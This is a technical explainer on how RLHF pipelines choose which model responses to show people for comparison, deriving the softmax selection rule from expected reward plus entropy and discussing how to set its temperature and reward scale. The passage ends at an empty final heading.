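# Softmax selection of model outputs for human feedback: trading expected reward against coverage

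## How comparisons of model outputs are collected, and the choice of which outputs to show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A language model can produce far more answers than anyone will read, so developers need a rule for choosing which two to show. One such rule, softmax selection, favours answers that already score well but leaves every other answer some chance of appearing. A single number, the temperature, controls how strongly it favours the high-scoring answers.

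Learning from compared pairs predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a reward predictor on their choices. Researchers later applied the method to text. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method is now one part of post-training, the wider set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

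### The feedback loop

The input to a language model is a prompt, and one complete output is a response. A round of feedback then runs like this:

1. A base model, meaning the language model that supplies the candidates, generates N responses to a prompt. These N responses are the candidate pool.
2. A selection rule picks two of them.
3. A person reads the pair and chooses one. The prompt, the pair and the choice together make one item of preference data.
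4. Developers fit a reward model to all the preference data so far. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the predicted reward.
5. Developers use the reward model to get better outputs. They may train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn higher predicted reward, or leave it alone and filter: sample n responses, keep the one with the highest predicted reward, discard the rest. The filter is known as best-of-n.

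In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with 100 candidates per prompt from Google's small Gemini Nano model. They refitted the reward model after every 32 choices and used best-of-n at the end. A larger reward model made the choices in place of people, a common way to save on human labour in this research. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also simulated the choices, with 16 candidates per prompt from a nine-billion-parameter model.

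Models can be retrained on new comparisons rarely or often. Asghari and colleagues compared an offline version, in which every pair comes from the original model, with a periodic version that retrained every 25,600 choices and an online version that updated every 64. The schedule matters for selection because a rule that relies on predicted reward can't be used until there are labels to train a reward model on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe this sequence for Anthropic's early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first gathered 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness on responses taken directly from a prompted-style model. They then fitted a reward model to the early data and used it to choose which responses people saw, usually the best of 16 samples, for another 52,000 comparisons. The last 22,000 came from models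 that they retrained roughly every week.

### From choices to a reward model

People do not choose consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response 68% of the time. People also disagree with each other. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their researchers and the crowdworkers they hired. A usable model of choice therefore has to give the probability of each choice.

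The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response i has a true reward rᵢ, a hidden score behind people's choices, and that the chance of preferring i to j depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the rewards differ by 1, the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability is about 0.88 if they differ by 2, and 0.5 if they are equal.

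Nobody can observe the true rewards, so developers look for predicted rewards that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison they compute the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\hat r_{\text{chosen}} - \hat r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where the hats mark predicted rewards, and they adjust the reward model to bring the average loss down. Suppose the reward model puts one response 1 unit above another. If the person picks the higher-scored response, the loss is 0.31; if the person picks the other, it is 1.31. The push on the predicted gap equals the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the person did *not* make, so it is 0.27 in the expected case and 0.73 in the surprising one. An expected answer still teaches something, but less.

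These formulas depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A predicted reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Bai and colleagues checked the formula's predicted probabilities against people's actual choices. The match was very close for reward models trained on helpfulness data alone, but models also trained on data about harm were slightly underconfident. Christiano and colleagues added a correction for mistakes, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a reward gap of 4 predicts a win rate of 93% instead of 98%, because people sometimes err even when the better option is obvious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, presents the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation: the fitted reward summarises what people responded to in the examples they saw,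 and the data do not fully determine it elsewhere.

Most of the trouble with selection arises because the rule that picks the pair relies only on predicted rewards, which can be badly wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the twelfth version of the model, a reward model based on user traffic predicted a win rate above 70%, the highest in the series, but engagement among real users fell. Engagement is only a stand-in for what users value, but it was what the team had set out to raise. The team afterwards treated any predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

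### Four candidates and room for two

For example, a pool of four candidates, A, B, C and D, with predicted rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, contains six pairs that a person could compare.

| Pair | Gap in predicted reward | Predicted chance that the first is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.73 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.73 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.73 |

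One policy is to always show the top scorers, pairing A with B or C. Every label then goes to responses that the reward model already rates highly. This works well for correcting overrated responses. If A does not deserve its score of 2, people will keep rejecting it and its score will fall. But if D deserves a 3 and the reward model gives it a 0, nobody will ever see D, and the mistake can be discovered only indirectly, through labels on similar responses.

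The opposite policy is to ignore the scores and pick a pair at random. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this passive exploration and describe it as the usual practice in RLHF. In the example, each pair has a one-in-six chance of being picked, so D appears in half of all queries. If D's score were too low, the comparisons would soon reveal it. But if D is as poor as its score suggests, half the labelling budget goes to comparisons with a response that best-of-4 would discard and a trained model would seldom produce.

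Random, or passive, selection samples from the base model, so common kinds of response appear often and rare ones hardly ever. When the base model is already good, that may be enough. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a selector that chose prompts with varied responses and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The study used online direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and drew fresh candidates from the current model at each step. The selector did not consistently improve win rate and made each round of querying and updating about 20 times slower, though it did prevent some collapses in general ability for one small model. The study tested only one selector, on models with seven billion parameters or fewer, so the result supports taking random selection seriously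 as a baseline but does not prove that active selection is pointless.

The scores also don't measure how much two outputs differ in meaning. B and C both have a predicted reward of 1, but they could be paraphrases of each other or could give opposite answers. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for the sentiment of a passage about drinking water. Among 16 responses, they rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." the most informative. A person who chooses between the first two reveals at most a preference about phrasing.

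### Why a query should contain good responses

In practice there are reasons to favour high-scoring responses when choosing which pairs to label, and how strong they are depends on who reads the pair and what happens to the reward model afterwards. There would be no obvious reason to favour these responses if labels existed only to teach the reward model about every possible response.

Sometimes users compare the outputs. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen on which a user had to choose the better of two responses. A poor response there wastes the user's time and reduces their goodwill toward the product. Paid annotators are not affected in the same way, but bad pairs can still spoil a conversation. In the interface that Bai and colleagues built, the chat continued from whichever response the person chose, and a typical conversation included about four comparisons. If both responses at the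 first turn were useless, the later comparisons would follow from a useless exchange. These concerns mostly do not apply when annotators judge isolated pairs.

The other reason applies whoever reads the responses. The reward model has to be accurate about the responses the language model will give *after* training, and training moves the language model towards high predicted reward. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse what happens when all the labelled responses come from the starting model. A reward model of limited flexibility fits those responses as well as it can. Once training changes the responses, that fit is generally no longer the best one, and even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would not fix this.

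Their experiment tested the remedy without collecting new data. They refitted the reward model, giving extra weight to old comparisons whose outputs the newer language model was more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Some of that gain came from a simultaneous change to the training objective. In a separate single run, the new objective alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

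Nie and colleagues measured the same kind of drift in production. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices correctly on the September batch of comparisons but only 57.2% on the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October data to the training set raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%. The product also changed between batches, so changes in the language model may not explain the whole drop.

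Good responses are harder to compare, however. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate as they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored highly. They suggested this may be because such pairs have similar scores, are rare in the data, and contain sophisticated answers that take more skill to tell apart. Human annotators also have this difficulty. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 models, and *Llama 2* (2023) shows that the share of pairs annotators marked as nearly equal rose steeply as the models improved. Labels comparing two excellent responses cover the range of quality that matters most, but they are also among the noisiest.

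### Measuring spread and departure

To trade high reward against variety, a selection rule needs variety as a number. Shannon entropy supplies one. If a rule shows candidate i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. With two responses and a 50/50 split, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the most that two outcomes allow. A 90/10 split has 0.33, and a rule that always shows the same response has 0. Entropy depends on the probabilities alone. It would be the same if the two responses were paraphrases.

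KL divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is 0.37 nats from the 90/10 split to the 50/50 split and 0.51 with the roles swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When q is uniform, the divergence equals the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of the other distribution, which here is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. A bonus for entropy therefore has the same effect as a penalty for diverging from uniform selection. Reinforcement learning on a reward model commonly includes a KL penalty too, with the starting language model as q, to keep the trained model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

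For a single draw from the four candidates, always showing A gives an expected predicted reward of 2 and an entropy of 0, while even odds give a reward of 1 and an entropy of 1.39. Showing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each gives a reward of 1.5 and an entropy of 1.04. Probabilities of 9/16 for A, 3/16 each for B and C, and 1/16 for D also give a reward of 1.5, but with an entropy of 1.12, the highest possible at that expected reward. This distribution is a softmax, in which each extra unit of predicted reward multiplies a candidate's probability by the same factor, here 3.

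## Deriving the softmax rule from expected reward plus entropy

A rule that trades predicted reward against entropy needs an exchange rate. Let pᵢ be the probability of showing candidate i on a single draw, and let τ, the temperature, be the value of one nat of entropy in units of reward. The developer looks for the probabilities that maximise

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i \hat r_i + \tau H(p)$$

The first term is the average predicted reward over many draws, and the second is a bonus for spreading the draws evenly. At τ = 1, the developer would accept a drop of 1 in expected predicted reward to gain one nat of entropy. Without the bonus, the best policy in the four-candidate example would always show A.

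### Solving for the probabilities

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. A Lagrange multiplier handles this constraint. It is a number λ, unknown at first, that multiplies the constraint and joins the objective:

$$\sum_i p_i \hat r_i - \tau \sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \lambda \Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

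$$\hat r_i - \tau(1 + \ln p_i) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for pᵢ gives

$$p_i = e^{(\lambda - \tau)/\tau} \, e^{\hat r_i/\tau}$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(r̂ᵢ/τ). Because they add up to 1, that factor must be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. The solution is the softmax rule:

$$p^*_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\hat r_j/\tau}$$

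Probabilities also cannot be negative. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) includes a second set of multipliers for that constraint, but they turn out to be zero. As pᵢ approaches zero, the gain per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the optimum gives every candidate a positive probability. The solution is a maximum because the second derivative with respect to each pᵢ is −τ/pᵢ, which is negative everywhere.

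In the example at τ = 1, the exponentials for A, B, C and D are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83. The probabilities are therefore 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072. The expected reward is 1.46 and the entropy is 1.16. Their sum, computed from the unrounded values, is 2.63.

That total is also the logarithm of 13.83. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$\hat r_i - \tau \ln p^*_i = \tau \ln Z$$

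for every candidate. The term −ln pᵢ is large for candidates that rarely come up, so a low reward goes with a high value for rarity. For A the two parts are 2 and 0.63, for B and C they are 1 and 1.63, and for D they are 0 and 2.63. The left side averages to J over many draws, so the best achievable value is

$$J(p^*) = \tau \ln \sum_i e^{\hat r_i/\tau}$$

Mathematicians call this expression log-sum-exp. It lies between the highest predicted reward and that reward plus τ ln N, here between 2 and 3.39. Its slope with respect to a candidate's predicted reward is that candidate's selection probability, so raising A's predicted reward by 0.01 raises the best value by about 0.0053. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) derives the softmax by differentiating log-sum-exp.

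### How far any other distribution falls short

A second proof needs no calculus. The rearranged formula says that r̂ᵢ equals τ ln p\*ᵢ + τ ln Z. Putting this into the objective for an arbitrary distribution p gives

$$J(p) = \tau \ln Z + \tau \sum_i p_i \ln p^*_i - \tau \sum_i p_i \ln p_i = J(p^*) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Every distribution therefore falls short of the best value by exactly τ times its KL divergence from the softmax. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the softmax is the only solution.

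| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Expected reward | Entropy | J at τ = 1 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 2.54 | 0.09 |
| 9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 0.002 |
| 0.534, 0.197, 0.197, 0.072 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 2.63 | 0 |

Moving almost three percentage points of probability onto A, as in the fourth row, lowers the objective by only 0.002. The objective is nearly flat around its peak, so small errors in the probabilities reduce it very little.

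*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses a more general form of the identity to measure what a learner loses by sampling from the softmax of an estimated reward when the true reward is unknown. At τ = 1, the shortfall is also a standard training loss for classifiers. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) expresses this loss as the divergence between the target label proportions and a softmax of the classifier's scores.

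Theory papers often state the result with a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives the unique solution and its value for a KL penalty relative to any reference distribution. With a uniform reference, the solution is the same softmax, and the maximum value is lower by τ ln N. In the example, it falls from 2.63 to 1.24.

### Fixing the reward or the entropy in advance

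A developer may not know how much expected reward to give up for a nat of entropy, but may be able to set a minimum for one of the two. For example, the developer could maximize entropy while keeping expected reward at or above 1.5, or maximize expected reward while keeping entropy at or above 1 nat. The solution to both problems is a softmax.

To see why, take the softmax at some temperature τ and write R\* for its expected reward and H\* for its entropy. Any other distribution, with expected reward R and entropy H, has a lower value of J:

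$$R + \tau H < R^* + \tau H^*$$

If R is at least R\*, then H must be below H\*, so the softmax has the most entropy of any distribution that earns at least R\*. If H is at least H\*, then R must be below R\*, so the softmax also earns the most reward of any distribution whose entropy is at least H\*.

Each requirement that involves a real trade-off has a temperature that meets it. In the example, these requirements are expected rewards between 1 and 2, or entropies between 0 and 1.39 nats. An expected reward of 1.5 requires τ = 0.91, which gives probabilities of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. An entropy of 1 nat requires τ = 0.72, which gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 and an expected reward of 1.60. A required reward of 0.8 involves no trade-off, because equal probabilities already give an expected reward of 1.

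The versions give different probabilities when one setting is used for many prompts. Suppose another prompt has candidates with predicted rewards of 20, 10, 10 and 0. A rule with fixed entropy would give them the same probabilities as the original four, but a rule with τ fixed at 1 would show the top candidate more than 99.9% of the time.

*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) starts from a constrained version of this optimization problem to choose among N sampled actions for a simulated robot. The constraint limits how far the chosen actions may diverge, on average, from those the robot's existing policy would produce. Its Lagrange multiplier becomes the temperature.

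The constrained problem comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann, studying gases, found that the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. This distribution has the most entropy of any with the same average energy. Replacing energy with negative reward gives the softmax rule, which is why researchers also call it Boltzmann or Gibbs sampling and call τ a temperature.

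Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, justified the formula without relying on physics. He argued that someone who has only partial information, such as an average, should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with it, because that distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". This argument does not carry over directly to choosing responses, because it concerns what to believe about an unknown state, and a developer sets the selection probabilities rather than inferring them. The reason for wanting entropy here has to be that varied responses make better training data.

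### The same rule from random noise

A program can also sample exactly from the softmax at temperature τ by adding independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to each predicted reward and showing the candidate with the highest total. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. To generate each noise value, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −τ ln(−ln u).

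Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, explain the result with visitors to a scientific poster. If students arrive at random at an average rate of 8 an hour and professors at 2 an hour, the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Now suppose that candidate i arrives at rate wᵢ = exp(r̂ᵢ/τ). The chance that it arrives first is

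$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The integral adds up, over all times t, the chance that i arrives at t and none of the others has arrived by then. At τ = 1, A arrives at rate 7.39 and the total rate is 13.83, so A comes first with probability 7.39/13.83 = 0.534.

The arrival time Tᵢ equals Eᵢ/wᵢ, where Eᵢ is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Taking logarithms gives

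$$-\tau \ln T_i = \hat r_i - \tau \ln E_i$$

The last term, −τ ln Eᵢ, is Gumbel noise with scale τ, so the candidate that arrives first is the one with the highest noisy reward. If the program shifts the noise to have mean zero, the highest noisy reward has mean τ ln Z = 2.63, which is also the maximum value of J.

With only A and B in the pool and τ = 1, this procedure shows A with probability 0.73. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person also prefers A to B with probability 0.73, because both formulas reduce to the logistic function of the reward gap.

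The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that a program can draw from the softmax in one pass through the scores without computing Z. If the noise were normally distributed instead, the selection probabilities would have no simple formula.

The noise does not represent the reward model's uncertainty, because its scale is the same for every candidate, whether people have labelled thousands of similar responses or none. Huijben and colleagues describe Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, a method for repeated choices among fixed options that gives each option its own noise scale. The method guarantees that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time, but the selection probabilities no longer have a formula.

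### What the argument assumes

These proofs take the objective as given. The case for using the softmax rule to collect feedback rests on three premises:

1. A response is more worth showing the higher its predicted reward, in direct proportion.
2. Shannon entropy measures the variety the developer wants.
3. Reward and entropy trade at a constant rate, τ.

The assumption of a constant exchange rate between reward and entropy matters least. A developer who has no fixed rate, but prefers more reward when entropy is equal and more entropy when reward is equal, will still choose a softmax, and the rate only determines which one. This is because, for any distribution outside the softmax family, some softmax has at least as much of both and more of one. The family here includes its two limits, which are choosing uniformly at random and always showing the highest-scoring output.

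The premise about predicted reward is more open to doubt. The mathematics works with any score, and researchers have used several:

- Dwaracherla and colleagues use the reward model's output directly, and call the method Boltzmann exploration.
- *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also uses a reward function, but to choose a final output. The temperature moves the result between an ordinary sample from the model and the best of n.
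- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a predicted win score to pick a rival for a response that another rule has already chosen.
- Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, choose roles for a language model to reason from, such as experts or stakeholders. Their score adds a term for how much a role contrasts with the others. They derive the softmax from reward plus entropy with the same Lagrange multiplier.

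For collecting feedback, the ideal score would measure how useful a person's label on the response would be. Predicted reward is only a rough guide to that. Labeling a high-scoring response may do little to improve the reward model if earlier labels have already established that response's quality. The score can also be wrong. If D's true reward is 3, the softmax at τ = 1 selects D on 7% of draws instead of the 61% it would get with the correct score.

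The premise about variety is also open to question because Shannon entropy is only one of several ways to measure how evenly a rule spreads its choices, even when no two candidates are paraphrases.

### Replacing Shannon entropy with a quadratic penalty

A simple alternative is to penalise the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent draws land on the same candidate. It is 1 if the rule always shows A and 0.25 if all four have even odds. The objective becomes

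$$\sum_i p_i \hat r_i - \frac{\tau}{2} \sum_i p_i^2$$

The same Lagrange method now gives

$$p_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r_i - \nu}{\tau}\right)$$

where ν is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Martins and Astudillo introduced this formula, which they call sparsemax, as a replacement for the softmax in classifiers and in neural attention, the mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input.

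At τ = 2, suppose A, B and C are above the cutoff and D is not. Their probabilities add up to (4 − 3ν)/2, which equals 1 when ν is 2/3. A then has a probability of 0.67, and B and C have 0.17 each. D's reward of 0 is below the cutoff, as assumed, so the rule never shows D at this τ. It shows D only when τ exceeds 4, and at τ = 1 or below it shows only A.

The two temperatures multiply different measures of variety, so comparing the rules at equal τ would be misleading. It is fairer to compare them at equal expected reward. The quadratic rule at τ = 2 has an expected reward of 1.67. The softmax rule with the same expected reward has probabilities of about 0.69, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.03, and shows D once in every 36 draws on average.

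The results differ because, as D's probability approaches zero, the gain per unit of added probability grows without limit under Shannon entropy but stays finite under the quadratic penalty. If D's reward is low enough, that finite gain is smaller than the reward lost by showing A, B or C less often, so D is never shown. Every candidate gets a chance under softmax because the rule uses Shannon entropy, and a developer who only wants variety can choose a penalty that doesn't guarantee this.

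Whether that chance is worth having depends on the accuracy of the reward model and the size of the pool. If D's low score is a mistake, the quadratic rule never shows D, so feedback on D cannot reveal the mistake. But in a large pool, the small chances of showing low-scoring candidates add up. With one candidate at a reward of 2 and 99 at 0, the softmax at τ = 1 shows the best candidate on only 7% of draws, while the quadratic rule at the same setting always shows it. Lowering the softmax temperature would raise that share without excluding any candidate.

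Kobayashi connects the two rules through Tsallis entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α that gives Shannon entropy at α = 0 and the quadratic measure at α = 1. Positive values of α can give low-scoring options zero probability, while negative values give them more probability than the softmax does. Kobayashi compared selection rules on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a score that rewarded exploration. The softmax did poorly overall. A version that drew a new α at random for each episode came first on one task and second on another, and plain random sampling came first on the third. Because the version with random α both varied α and departed from Shannon entropy, the experiment does not show which change helped. It also did not involve people labelling text.

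## What the temperature controls

Once a developer has adopted the softmax rule, the temperature τ is the one number left to choose. Its effect is easiest to see with two candidates at a time. The sum Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, leaving

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)/\tau}$$

At τ = 1, a candidate that scores one unit higher than another is 2.72 times as likely to appear. The factor is 7.39 at τ = 0.5 and 1.65 at τ = 2.

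As τ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit for any gap in score, however small, and the top candidate takes all the probability. Candidates that tie for the top score share it equally. As τ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the rule becomes uniform random selection. For the four candidates with predicted rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, the probabilities change as follows:

| τ | A | B and C, each | D | Expected reward | Entropy |
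|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The biggest changes are at the bottom of the ranking. D appears about once in 14 draws at τ = 1, once in 70 at τ = 0.5 and once in 3,100 at τ = 0.25. If D's low score is a mistake, sampling at τ = 0.25 will almost never reveal it.

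### The price of one more nat

The general relation between reward and entropy comes from differentiating the softmax formula. Its logarithm is ln pᵢ = r̂ᵢ/τ − ln Z, and the slope of ln Z with respect to τ is −E[r̂]/τ², where E[r̂] is the expected predicted reward. Therefore

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\tau} = -\frac{p_i\,(\hat r_i - E[\hat r])}{\tau^2}$$

Raising τ moves probability from candidates that score above the current average to those that score below it. The average falls as τ rises, so a good but not top candidate can gain probability at first and lose it later. With predicted rewards of 2, 1.5, 0 and 0, the second candidate's probability rises from 0 to a peak of 0.32 near τ = 1.1, then falls towards 0.25. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for text that a model writes piece by piece. Apart from some edge cases, the probability of a given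 output has a single peak as the temperature rises.

Multiplying each slope by r̂ᵢ and adding them up gives the slope of expected reward. Entropy equals ln Z − E[r̂]/τ, so its slope follows too:

$$\frac{dE[\hat r]}{d\tau} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{\tau^2}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{\tau^3}$$

Here Var(r̂) is the variance of predicted reward over draws from the softmax. Unless every candidate has the same score, a higher temperature always means less expected reward and more entropy. Dividing one slope by the other gives

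$$\frac{dE[\hat r]}{dH} = -\tau$$

The softmax distributions form a frontier along which entropy can increase only if expected reward falls, and τ is the amount of reward lost per nat gained at each point. At τ = 1, an extra 0.01 nats lowers expected reward by about 0.01. The loss per nat grows as entropy increases. In the example, raising τ from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.43 nats, with an average loss of 0.69 units of reward per nat, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.16 nats, with an average loss of 1.35 units per nat.

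Only experiments can measure how much each nat of coverage helps in training a reward model. A small loss of expected reward per nat isn't a reason to stop at a low temperature, since theoretical guarantees on what can be learned from the labels get worse as τ falls.

### A limit on the lost reward

The most that a given τ can cost follows from the objective J, expected reward plus τ times entropy. Always showing the top candidate has zero entropy, so its value of J is just the top score, r̂_max. The softmax has the highest J of any distribution, so its value must be at least as large:

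$$E[\hat r] + \tau H(p^*) \ge \hat r_{\max}$$

Entropy over N candidates cannot exceed ln N, which gives

$$\hat r_{\max} - E[\hat r] \le \tau H(p^*) \le \tau \ln N$$

In the example at τ = 1, the actual loss is 0.54 and the two limits are 1.16 and 1.39.

The limits are loose because the top candidate always keeps some probability. The exact loss is τ(H(p\*) + ln p_max), where p_max is that probability. With 100 candidates, the worst pool has one candidate 3.63τ above 99 equal ones. The loss is then 2.63τ, compared with a limit of 4.61τ.

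Still, the simple limit shows that τ should depend on pool size. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 only if τ is at most 0.36 with four candidates, 0.18 with 16 and 0.11 with 100. A temperature that works for four candidates may therefore be too high for pools of 16 or 100, the sizes that Asghari and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues used.

### Temperature depends on the reward scale

τ is measured in predicted reward per nat, so a setting of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know the reward model's scale.

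Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, as with the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can choose the constant for convenience. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes the common choice of shifting the scores so that labellers' example answers have an average score of zero.

Multiplying the scores is different, because the softmax depends only on the ratio r̂/τ. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. If the scores of the four candidates double to 4, 2, 2 and 0, τ = 1 gives the probabilities in the table's row for τ = 0.5.

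The Bradley–Terry model gives the reward scale some meaning. If a reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate, the softmax odds at τ = 1 match people's odds of preferring one candidate to another. But the fitted scale can be too large or too small. Careless labels shrink it. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a reward model without their correction would learn a gap of 2.65 when the true gap is 4.

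Overfitting stretches the reward scale. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by widening all the gaps between rewards, without limit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, warns that noisy or outlying values of such unbounded rewards can destabilise reinforcement learning. The team found that it did not need its techniques for stabilising training when it used a stronger reward model with 72 billion parameters.

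The scale of the scores can therefore drift each time developers retrain the reward model. If one update stretches the scores from 2, 1, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 2, 0, the ranking stays the same, but with τ still at 1, D's share of draws falls from 7.2% to 1.4%. After a few such updates, the rule would almost always show the top scorer, even though nobody had changed a setting. Training a language model may be less sensitive to scale than softmax selection, where scale directly affects the probabilities. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, followed similar training trajectories with and without reward scaling.

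One remedy is to standardise the scores for each prompt:

$$z_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{standard deviation}(\hat r)}$$

During reinforcement learning, Dang and colleagues standardise rewards within each prompt's group of responses, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also standardises rewards. The four candidates' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standardised scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A temperature of 1 on this scale gives A a probability of 0.65, however much retraining has stretched the original scores.

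Standardising also discards the size of the differences between scores. A pool scored 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 would get the same probabilities as one with scores 100 times larger, even though its predicted differences are negligible. An outlier's probability can rise sharply. In a pool with one candidate at 2 and 99 at 0, standardising raises the top candidate's probability at a temperature of 1 from 7% to more than 99%.

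Another remedy is to fix the entropy and solve for τ. Entropy rises with τ, so a program can find the right value by bisection. An entropy of H nats is what e^H equally likely candidates would have, so 1 nat corresponds to about 2.7 candidates. With a target of 1 nat, if the rewards in the example double, the program raises τ from 0.72 to 1.44 and the probabilities stay the same. A target below ln 2 cannot be reached when two candidates tie for the top score. Like standardising, fixing the entropy also discards information about how much the candidates on a prompt differ.

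A developer who wants to keep those differences can instead correct the scale once after each retraining. Using a set of human comparisons that were not used to fit the reward model, the developer finds the single multiplier that makes the logistic formula best fit people's choices, then applies it to every score. If the gaps have become twice as wide as those choices justify, the multiplier will be about 0.5. This is probably the better default because it undoes the drift and still lets the rule strongly favour the top candidate on prompts where the responses differ in quality.

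### Selection temperature and decoding temperature

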